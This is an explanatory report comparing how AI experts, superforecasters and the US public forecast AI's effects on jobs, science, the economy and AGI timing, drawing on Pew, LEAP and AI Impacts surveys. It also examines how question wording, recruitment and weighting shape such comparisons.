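Experts most often said that AI would make little difference to the number of jobs for doctors, teachers and musicians. For doctors, 63% of experts said so, though 84% expected AI to improve medical care. They seem to have pictured AI mostly as a tool for doctors rather than a replacement.

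The public expected more job losses in medicine than experts did, but only 26% thought that AI in 2024 would make a medical diagnosis better than people whose job it is, compared with 41% of experts. Some people may expect AI to improve a great deal over 20 years, while others may expect employers to replace staff with something cheaper and worse. Some may associate AI with bad news and choose the gloomier answer each time, but that would not explain why the public worried less than experts about truckers and lawyers.

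The public wasn't consistently sceptical about what AI will be able to do. Four in ten adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "think on its own" within 20 years, compared with a quarter of experts. The public was also more likely to rate AI causing major harm to humans as extremely or very likely (35%, compared with 20% of experts), but far less likely to say the same of AI making humans more productive (17%, compared with 74%). Many Americans seem to expect AI to be more independent and less useful than experts do. However, Pew didn't define "think on its own", and experts may have taken the phrase to mean something more demanding.

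### Where the groups agree

Both groups were pessimistic about AI's effect on elections and the news. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect on elections, while 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected a negative one. More than half of each group (56% of experts and 51% of the public) expected a negative effect on the news people get.

Experts and the public shared several worries about AI. In each group, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI, and about two-thirds or more were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both also worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much, and had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

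The experts' confidence in companies varied with where they worked. Among those at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% at private companies. A stake in the industry may well affect such answers, but it can't explain the optimism of the expert sample as a whole. Academics outnumbered company staff by about three to one, and 55% of the academics expected AI to have a positive impact on the country.

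### Which answers could be scored

Most of Pew's questions, including the one about AI's impact on the country, measure attitudes, so later events can't prove the answers right or wrong. The answers may also depend heavily on the survey, since the share of positive answers was more than twice as high when FRI asked its own public sample the 20-year question in 2026.

The questions about occupations come closest to scorable forecasts, because government statisticians count cashiers and truck drivers, so anyone will be able to check in 2044 whether there are fewer of them than in 2024. But Pew asked whether AI would *lead to* fewer jobs. If the number of cashiers halves, online shopping and ordinary self-checkout machines might account for most of the fall. The number of truck drivers could grow because Americans order more goods, even if AI has taken over some routes. To score these answers,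 economists would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI, and they would probably disagree.

The answers also don't show how large a change respondents expect. A respondent who expects trucking to lose 1% of its jobs and one who expects it to lose 90% would both choose "fewer jobs".

The percentages are also shares of people, not probabilities, so scoring them as forecasts would be misleading. Suppose the 62% of experts who expected fewer trucking jobs were treated as a 62% forecast, and the public's 33% as a 33% forecast. If the number of jobs fell, the experts would get a Brier score of 0.14 and the public 0.45. But the 62% could be people who were nearly certain or people who were only just leaning that way, and the score would be the same either way. The calculation would also count the 21% of the public who weren't sure as if they had bet against job losses.

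Pew asked how likely some outcomes were, on a scale from "extremely likely" to "not at all likely". The answers show something of respondents' confidence, but "very likely" might mean 70% to one person and 95% to another. The outcomes are also vague. For example, US output per hour will almost certainly be higher in 2044, but respondents couldn't say how much of the increase they expected AI to cause.

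Pew also asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. About half of experts said yes, compared with 13% of the public. The question has no deadline, so later events could confirm a yes answer but not refute it.

The questions about AI in 2024 are easier to test. Researchers could have settled the medical diagnosis question, at least for a particular AI system and set of cases, by comparing the system with practising doctors. However, the result would have shown which group knew more about existing technology, not which was better at predicting the future.

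Pew could have avoided most of these problems by showing both groups the current number of truck drivers and asking for a low, middle and high estimate for 2030. Statisticians could then score the answers within a few years. But the answers would no longer isolate AI's effect on truckers' jobs, which is what most people want to know.

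## Where experts, superforecasters and the public give different numbers

Pew's respondents could say that they expected fewer truck drivers, but not how many fewer. LEAP's panellists have to give figures, and FRI asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions, with the same dates and resolution rules. In the first three waves, in 2025, the public usually expected less progress from AI than experts did, although the groups' answers overlapped a great deal.

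### How LEAP compares the groups

LEAP's experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The superforecasters and the public answer the same surveys. Each survey has five or six questions, on subjects such as the money and electricity going into AI, its capabilities, its adoption and its effects on society. FRI shows respondents past data where any exist and asks them to explain their forecasts in writing. It plans to continue the surveys for at least three years and repeat some questions to track how the same people's views change.

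FRI pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The public also spends less time on each survey, so careless answers might explain some of the differences. To check, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other, so carelessness probably isn't the main explanation.

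### Experts usually expect more than the public

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 14 questions where it is clear which answers imply more AI progress. They left out questions about outcomes such as the number of white-collar jobs, which more capable AI might raise or lower. Most of the 14 questions covered several years, and many required low, middle and high estimates, so they produced 68 forecasts. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of these, expected more in 21%, and was statistically indistinguishable from experts in 9% (percentages are rounded).

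These percentages measure how often the groups differed, but not by how much. With more than a thousand members of the public in the sample, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The 68 forecasts also aren't independent, since someone who expects fast progress by 2027 will probably expect it by 2030 too.

Murphy and colleagues measure the size of the differences with a statistic called Cliff's delta. For each forecast, they pair every expert with every member of the public. They count the pairs in which the expert expects more progress, subtract the pairs in which the member of the public does, and divide by the total number of pairs. The result is 0 if neither group tends to be higher, and 1 if every expert expects more progress than every member of the public.

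Across the 68 forecasts, the result was 0.16, or 16 percentage points. If no pairs were tied, the expert would expect more progress in 58% of them and the member of the public in 42%. If both groups' answers followed bell curves of the same width, 39% of the public would expect more progress than the median expert.

The gaps on some questions are larger than the average, which includes forecasts on which the public was higher. The average also describes only the people who took part. FRI weighted the public's medians to match the US population, but it calculated Cliff's delta and the significance tests from unweighted answers.

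### Where the gaps are widest

The table ranks several gaps by the public's figure as a share of the experts'. Most figures come from Murphy and colleagues. The data centre estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey in late 2025. The harm estimate comes from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June 2026.

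| Forecast | Experts | Public | Public's figure as a share of experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 35% | 56% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of US sales of recently approved drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Chance that AI is at least a "technology of the century" by 2040 | 63% | 43% | 68% |
| Chance that AI is at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040 | 32% | 22% | 69% |
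| Share of papers in three scientific fields that engage with AI, 2030 | 35% | 29% | 82% |
| Global capacity of hyperscale data centres, 2030 | 92 GW | 83 GW | 90% |

The forecasts of AI's historical importance use a scale that the writer Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below. Credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity is a technology of the century (level 8), and agriculture is a technology of the millennium (level 9). Level 10, the highest, is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. Respondents divided 100% between the levels according to how likely they thought AI was to reach each one by 2040. The table shows averages rather than medians. The gap over whether AI will be a technology of the century is 20 percentage points, twice the gap over drugs.

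Experts expected AI to feature in 32% of physics papers, 37% of materials science papers and 37% of medical papers in 2030, while the public expected 27%, 30% and 30%. Murphy and colleagues say the public expects two-thirds as much diffusion into science as experts do, but in these forecasts the ratio is about four-fifths. Both groups expected a large increase from the 2022 figure of about 3%.

The groups were closest on data centres. The International Energy Agency put the combined capacity of hyperscale centres, which have about 100 megawatts each, at 36 gigawatts in 2024 and projected 62 to 108 gigawatts for 2030. All three groups' medians fall within that range. Companies plan large data centres years ahead, so their growth may be easier to agree on than AI's place in history.

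The public diverges from experts on questions with a measured starting point and an early deadline, as well as on vague or distant ones. Its median forecasts for AI-assisted work hours and driverless taxi rides in 2030 were only 55% to 60% of the experts'.

Experts expected rapid growth in AI companionship and AI's electricity use, though Murphy and colleagues don't list either among the major differences between experts and the public. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support or similar purposes in 2030 and 30% in 2040, up from 6% in 2025. The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. At least three-quarters of experts gave a central forecast of 5% or more for AI's share of electricity use in 2030.

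In LEAP, superforecasters gave a 70% chance, twice the public's figure, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. But in Pew's survey, the public was more likely than experts to say that major harm from AI was very likely. Pew didn't define major harm, so its respondents may have imagined something different. LEAP's result is also consistent with the public expecting AI to have smaller effects of every kind, including bad ones.

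On a few questions, the public expected faster change than experts or superforecasters did. FRI asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The public's median forecast was the end of 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'.

The public also expected a larger share of LEAP's panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid (26%, versus the experts' 23%). Both groups were forecasting the panellists' votes, so the public's higher figure could reflect its opinion of the panel more than its opinion of AI.

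### New drugs: more by 2027, less by 2040

In the second wave, FRI asked what share of US sales revenue from recently approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods available only after 2022. The question covered 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median member of the public forecast 2.5% for 2027 and 15% for 2040, while the median expert forecast 1.6% and 25%. Experts therefore expected the share to grow almost sixteenfold over those 13 years, compared with sixfold for the public.

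The next table gives Cliff's delta in percentage points for each estimate. Positive numbers mean that experts tended to give higher answers than the public.

| Year | Low estimate (25th percentile) | Middle estimate (50th) | High estimate (75th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −26 | −19 | −9 |
| 2030 | −14 | −4 (not significant) | +6 (not significant) |
| 2040 | +12 | +28 | +37 |

The numbers rise down each column because experts expected faster growth, and from left to right because experts gave wider ranges. For 2040, the median expert's high estimate was 43%, compared with the public's 23%. Murphy and colleagues found the same tendency across their questions. Individuals' uncertainty about their own answers made up 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts and 37% in the public's. Some of the public's apparent scepticism may therefore be a reluctance to give high upper estimates.

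New drugs usually take a decade or more to get from discovery to approval, so very few from post-2022 methods could be on sale by 2027. Experts may have allowed for this delay more than the public did, and expected approvals to rise sharply in the 2030s. Alternatively, the public may have started from a small number and raised it only modestly for each later date, as people often do when they forecast fast growth. FRI could test the first explanation by telling a random half of the public respondents how long clinical trials take and seeing whether this lowers their 2027 forecasts.

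This question accounts for nine of the 68 forecasts in the overall comparison, including four of the roughly 14 on which the public expected more progress than experts. If FRI had asked only about 2040, the public would have looked more consistently cautious.

The median superforecaster's answer for 2040 was 45%, three times the public's. Drug discovery was the only subject on which superforecasters were more optimistic than experts in the first three waves. But experts disagreed with each other more than any two groups did. A quarter of them said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more.

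### Experts and superforecasters mostly agree

Superforecasters did not differ significantly from experts in 69% of the 68 forecasts. They expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. They gave lower forecasts for AI's electricity use and its impact on society, and their median for driverless rides in 2030 was less than half the experts'.

The 69% makes experts and superforecasters look closer than they are, because small samples make differences harder to detect. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded to that survey. With samples of those sizes, Cliff's delta has to reach about 16 points for a difference between experts and superforecasters to be statistically significant, but only about 8 points for a difference between experts and the public. The average size of the gap is a fairer comparison. It was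 9.8 points between experts and superforecasters and 16 between experts and the public.

In spring 2026, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than experts did. Forecasting Research Institute researchers defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. This three-year difference is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

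Forecasts barely differed between the four expert fields, and only 7.8% of the comparisons between fields were statistically significant. Each field had only about 60 to 100 respondents in the second wave, so a single comparison would often miss a gap as large as the average one between experts and the public. But if gaps of that size were common, about a third of the comparisons should have been significant. This counts against the popular idea that economists are much more sceptical of AI than the people who build it. Experts disagree widely, but their field is little help in predicting their forecasts.

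### How views of AI's importance have changed

FRI asked about AI's historical importance in the first wave (mid-2025) and again in the eighth (April and May 2026). It calculated each respondent's expected level from the probabilities they gave, so someone who gave levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each would score 7.5.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
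| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This comparison includes only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new or departing panellists can't explain the change in their answers. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

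The most common view among superforecasters also changed. In the first wave, the largest share (38%) thought a "technology of the decade" was the most likely outcome. By the eighth wave, the largest share (43%) thought a "technology of the century" was most likely. The share of experts who held this view rose from 38% to 53%.

FRI reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The upward shift in the averages is therefore the net result of changes in both directions.

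Superforecasters may have underestimated AI and corrected themselves as new models appeared. This would count against the criticism that they revise their forecasts too slowly, although they also had more to correct. But FRI published the first wave's results in November 2025, so superforecasters could have seen the experts' higher numbers and moved towards them. The gap would then have narrowed partly because one group copied the other. Nobody can check which group was closer to the truth until 2040, and even then people will disagree about whether AI is comparable to electricity or to credit cards.

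### Forecasts of the economy

The groups' forecasts differ much less on economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) reports forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5%, above the 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict. Every group's median forecast also included substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 and small declines in the share of adults in the labour force, consistent with an ageing population.

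Respondents may have based their growth forecasts on the long and fairly steady history of growth rates, whatever they thought of AI. That could explain this agreement despite the 20-point gap over whether AI will be a technology of the century. Economists cited past growth rates, slow adoption and demographic pressures to explain why they didn't expect a sharper break. Two people can also both answer 2.5% for different reasons, one expecting weak AI in a healthy economy and the other powerful AI held back by slow adoption.

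To separate such views, Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents then forecast the economy under each scenario. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress.

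Economists expected annual growth of 3.5% if progress is rapid. In that scenario, they also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. Experts as a whole expected growth of around 4% and attributed about half of the fall in the labour force, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Those would be large changes, but the United States had similar growth after the Second World War and similar participation before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

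Asking for forecasts under each scenario also helps show why forecasters disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben both give rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If Ana expects 3% growth with rapid progress and Ben expects 6%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.8%, and the whole difference comes from their views of how powerful AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues found that such views explained most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy, and that disagreement about how fast AI would improve mattered less. They also found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within them.

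A later LEAP survey suggests that the public, too, may expect AI to have less effect even when it assumes the same capabilities. In June and July 2026, FRI asked the panel to forecast annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing ones from patients.

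In the study by Karger and colleagues, economists and the public made similar growth forecasts but differed on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with more AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported all three.

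## Why answers from different surveys are hard to compare

In LEAP, every group answers the same questions, but many claims about experts and the public are based on comparing surveys by different organisations. Pew and FRI both asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, and their results show how much the answers can depend on the survey.

| Expect a positive impact | Pew, August–October 2024 | LEAP, April–May 2026 |
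|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 56% | 57.5% |
| Public | 17% | 42.0% |
| Gap between them | 39 points | 15.5 points |

Experts in the two surveys gave almost the same answer, while the public's answers were 25 percentage points apart. Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to be positive in Pew's survey, but less than one and a half times as likely in LEAP.

### Where the 25 points could come from

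The surveys were about 20 months apart, but that probably explains little of the gap between their results. In Pew's polls, the share of American adults more excited than concerned about AI barely changed over the first ten of those months, from August 2024 to June 2025. Opinion could have changed after that, but a rise of 25 points in less than a year would be remarkable.

The answer options could matter much more. Both surveys counted people who chose "somewhat" or "very" positive, but Pew also let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, or that they weren't sure. Almost half of the public chose one of these, according to the Pew Research Center. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the positive share for its question. If LEAP offered neither option, people who would have chosen them had to answer positive or negative. If Pew had done the same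 and these people had split in the same ratio as everyone else, its 17% would have become 33%, which would account for 16 points of the 25-point gap. About half of them would have had to choose a positive answer to account for the whole gap.

But removing those options should have raised the experts' figure too. Among Pew's experts who picked a side, 79% were positive, compared with 57.5% of LEAP's experts. Missing options could explain the public's answers only if LEAP's experts were much more pessimistic than Pew's, by just enough to hide the effect. LEAP probably did offer some kind of middle answer. On a related question in the same survey, 36.9% of the public expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions and 39% expected it to make them worse, so about a quarter gave some other response.

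Pew's low figure doesn't seem to be a fluke. *Research Methodologies*, by Rainie and Anderson, reports an Ipsos poll for Elon University about AI's effect on daily life. Like Pew's survey, it offered a middle option and a "don't know". The poll found that 17% expected a positive effect, 29% a negative one and 31% an equal mix, while 23% didn't know.

Recruitment is the most likely explanation for most of the difference. Pew recruits its panel at random, but most of LEAP's public participants had already stayed with FRI projects that lasted several weeks. These people are probably more comfortable with new technology than the average American. They had also been answering questions about AI for months, which may have changed their views.

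Weighting can't remove this difference. If FRI has too few Republicans over 60, it has to give more weight to the ones in its sample, who enjoy long online studies and may think about AI differently from other Republicans their age.

FRI could test why the results differ by putting Pew's exact question to a random half of its public sample. If about 17% of that half answered positively, the wording or the answer options would be responsible. If the figure stayed near 42%, the most likely cause would be how participants were recruited.

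Even the agreement between Pew's and LEAP's experts may be a coincidence, because differences in who took part could have offset differences in how the questions were asked. Pew's experts all lived in the United States, and four in ten were students. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, and about a third live outside North America.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

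The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from asking similar people different questions. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has done this several times. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

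The order of those dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues told both groups of respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, which counts against Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that full automation has a later date because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues also assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from asking more cautious people about occupations.

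Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap. It may have arisen because respondents in the occupations version first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Picturing a surgeon at work brings to mind awkward parts of the job that are easy to overlook when imagining a machine doing "every task" in the abstract.

The choice of question also affects how much opinion seems to have changed. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so researchers' median forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

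Surveys also differ in whether they fix the year or the probability. A fixed-year question gives a date and asks for the chance that something will have happened by then. A fixed-probability question gives a chance, such as 50%, and asks for the year. Someone who sees a 50% chance by 2045 should also name 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. But AI Impacts' respondents have tended to imply later dates when given fixed years. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. If one survey asked experts for a year and another asked the public for a probability, the question form alone could make the public seem to expect the milestone a decade later than experts do.

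LEAP's questions about METR's software tasks show that a question's form can also change how large a disagreement appears. In April and May 2026, FRI asked how long a task AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so the groups appeared to agree. When FRI asked the same people what year the task length would reach eight hours, superforecasters and the public were nine years apart.

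The public's medians imply that task length would double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, then take another ten years to reach eight hours. Some respondents may have expected progress to stall. Others may have given a reasonable number for 2026 and a distant year for the eight-hour milestone without checking that the two were consistent. Asking respondents to predict task length in 2030 would help distinguish these explanations.

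The answer format can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In research that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Few AI milestones involve chances that small, so the format should affect forecasts of them much less.

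### Effort and incentives

People who answer identically worded questions may not put in the same effort. The median superforecaster spent about an hour longer on each LEAP survey than the median member of the public, or about 16 minutes per question compared with five. The true difference may be larger, because FRI's timer stops when people leave the page, even to look something up.

Superforecasters also write longer explanations. Murphy and colleagues found that 23% of theirs were over 200 words, compared with 8% of experts'.

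Pay doesn't explain why superforecasters do this extra work. Experts who take the median time earn about $227 an hour, and superforecasters about $56. FRI puts the public's rate at $13.71. Superforecasters may work harder because they enjoy forecasting or have a reputation to protect.

If they turn out more accurate than the public, some of their lead may therefore come from the extra hour rather than better judgement. Paying a random half of the public sample to spend 90 minutes would show how much. FRI's comparison of good and bad forecasters within that sample can't show this, because it doesn't measure how more research would have changed either group's answers.

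Surveys also differ in whether they offer prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people forecast more accurately when their rewards depended on a proper scoring rule. Pew and AI Impacts did not reward accuracy, so their respondents had less reason to look up a figure or avoid letting their hopes influence their answers.

LEAP's incentives, however, work better for some questions than others. A prize for a forecast about December can arrive within months, but a forecast about 2040 can't be scored for many years. The question about AI's impact on the country has no outcome to score, so accuracy prizes are unlikely to explain the 25-point difference from Pew. Effort might explain some of it. LEAP's participants may answer differently because they have just spent half an hour reading and writing about AI, while Pew aims for surveys that take only ten to 15 minutes.

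### The dispute over the scenario question

In LEAP's first wave, FRI described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, the experts predicted that 28% would choose slow progress and 23% would choose rapid.

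In its November 2025 results, FRI reported these figures as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expected share can differ from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem, and a pseudonymous writer on the forum took up the argument with FRI. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the report had confused:

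- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than the other scenarios?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI asked the third question. Its report described the second question in a footnote, and presented the answers in the main text as if FRI had asked the first.

Even a perfectly logical forecaster can give one probability that progress will be rapid and another that a panel will say it was. In one of titotal's examples, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, but would wrongly choose "rapid" 20% of the time if progress was slower. The panel then has about a 36% chance of choosing "rapid", made up of a 21% chance of doing so correctly and a 15% chance of doing so wrongly.

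Forecasts of the share of votes are even harder to compare. Suppose Lena gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Titotal reports that FRI scores the question by squared error, so her best answer is 26%, the average of the two vote shares weighted by their chances. If FRI used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 10%. Most readers would want to know the 20% chance she gives rapid progress, which neither answer shows.

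Probably few respondents understood what FRI was asking. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question. Some respondents probably gave the chance of each scenario and others the share of votes, so the published averages mix the two.

FRI corrected its report and its forum post but defended the question itself. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but FRI can score predictions of their votes by counting them. Ezra Karger of FRI argued that the format also helps with stubborn respondents. If someone will call progress rapid whatever happens, their own opinion is not very informative, but their prediction of what their colleagues will say might be.

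Titotal accepted the case for questions that FRI can score, but replied that a single number combines a respondent's view of AI with their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening, or may think that panellists will answer at random. Titotal proposed asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that FRI could score. This would make the survey longer, but that seems worthwhile for the question readers care about most.

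Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow-progress scenario, household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents who expected less had no lower option. By labelling this scenario "slow", FRI may also have nudged people towards expecting more. FRI replied that the phrase "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and it agreed to include that qualification when reporting the results. Some other respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which suggests that people read the same description very differently.

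The dispute concerns one of 18 questions, and Karger and titotal agree that it doesn't overturn the report's main findings. But it does affect how groups compare on that question. The public's average for "rapid" was slightly higher than the experts', and if the two groups misread the question at different rates, we can learn almost nothing from that difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute still uses scenarios. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked people to consider a given level of AI progress and forecast what would follow. Respondents don't have to predict a vote, but their answers still depend on how they picture the scenario.

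### Experts who don't respond

Most experts invited to these surveys don't take part. Pew heard from 12% of the experts on its list. Murphy and colleagues count 280 participants from an expanded list of 4,013 experts, or 7%. The 280 seems to exclude people who joined on a colleague's recommendation. The rate was about 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% after the first wave.

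A low response rate is a problem only if the people who reply are atypical, but there are signs that they often are. According to Murphy and colleagues, respondents to AI Impacts' first survey had less experience and fewer citations than other invitees, and people with those traits tended to expect human-level AI sooner. The survey may therefore have made the field seem to expect faster progress than it did.

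FRI tries to correct for this with a method called raking. It adjusts how much each person's answers count until the sample matches the original list of invitees on one trait, such as age. It then does the same for the next trait, which slightly upsets the match on the first, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match closely. For experts, the traits are age, gender, education, continent, experience, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top AI laboratory. FRI also gives equal weight to each of four groups of experts, namely computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.

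| Share of LEAP experts | Invited | Responded | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |

After reweighting, each laboratory employee counts as about two people, and each person with ties to effective altruism counts as less than half of one. FRI defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The main results barely changed, so they don't seem to result from the sample having too many people with these ties.

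Raking works only if the laboratory staff who replied think like those who didn't. If the people working on the newest models were too busy to reply, or worried about revealing secrets, giving their colleagues' answers more weight would not recover their views. FRI could look for such a difference by following up much more persistently with a random sample of non-respondents, perhaps offering a larger fee, and comparing their answers with those of the original respondents.

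FRI could weight its experts and Pew could not, because FRI matched them to its own list of invitees rather than to the whole profession. Its results therefore describe the people it chose to invite, not all AI experts. An equally sound survey by another organisation could get different answers because it started from a different list.

### What a fair comparison requires

To compare two groups fairly, researchers need to ask both the same question at the same time, give them the same information and set the resolution rule in advance. They also need to describe who was in each group and how it was recruited.

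Comparisons that don't meet these conditions can create false agreement as well as false disagreement. LEAP's experts expected AGI in 2050, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047. These dates are close, but FRI's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and depends on a panel vote. The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will vote before 2100 that AGI has arrived, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057.

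The surveys were also more than two years apart. AI Impacts' median forecast for tasks moved by 13 years between surveys only a year apart, so groups surveyed in different years can seem to disagree even if they would have given the same answer on the same day. Even within LEAP's survey, some panellists may have seen evidence that others hadn't, because METR added a new model to its results on 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed.

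If every group sees the same information, their forecasts can still be compared even when that information is wrong. FRI showed everyone an outdated starting value for AI-assisted work hours, which may have lowered all the forecasts. But it can't explain why experts gave higher forecasts than the public unless one group relied on it more.

LEAP comes closest to meeting all these conditions, at least on questions that FRI can resolve from published data. Its weakest point is the label "the public". FRI has been open about how it recruited this group, but the 25-point gap between the group and Pew's respondents is a reason for caution in presenting its forecasts as the views of ordinary Americans.

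## Whether anyone anticipated the generative AI surge of 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Programs that generate text and images had been improving for years, but journalists treated ChatGPT's success as a shock, and people now date the surge in generative AI to 2022.

Anticipating the generative AI surge could mean predicting that language and image models would get much better, that many millions of people would use a product built on them, or that either would happen as soon as 2022. A forecaster could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Hindsight also leads people to overrate their foresight, because almost anyone interested in computers can remember thinking that computers would write essays one day. A fair test counts only forecasts recorded beforehand with a date or a number.

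### AI researchers in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, asking when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a pop song. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it chose to. The answers are therefore forecasts of capability and can't show whether anyone expected a popular product. None of the tasks was drawing a picture from a written description, so the survey did not cover image generators.

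The table compares forecasts for 12 of the tasks with the year AI first did each one, as judged by the writer Scott Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). It has two columns for 2016 because Grace and colleagues' published estimates combine answers to fixed-probability and fixed-year questions, while Alexander used only the fixed-probability answers, which were given as years.

| Task | 2016 survey, both forms | 2016 survey, years only | 2022 survey, years only | Achieved |
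|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
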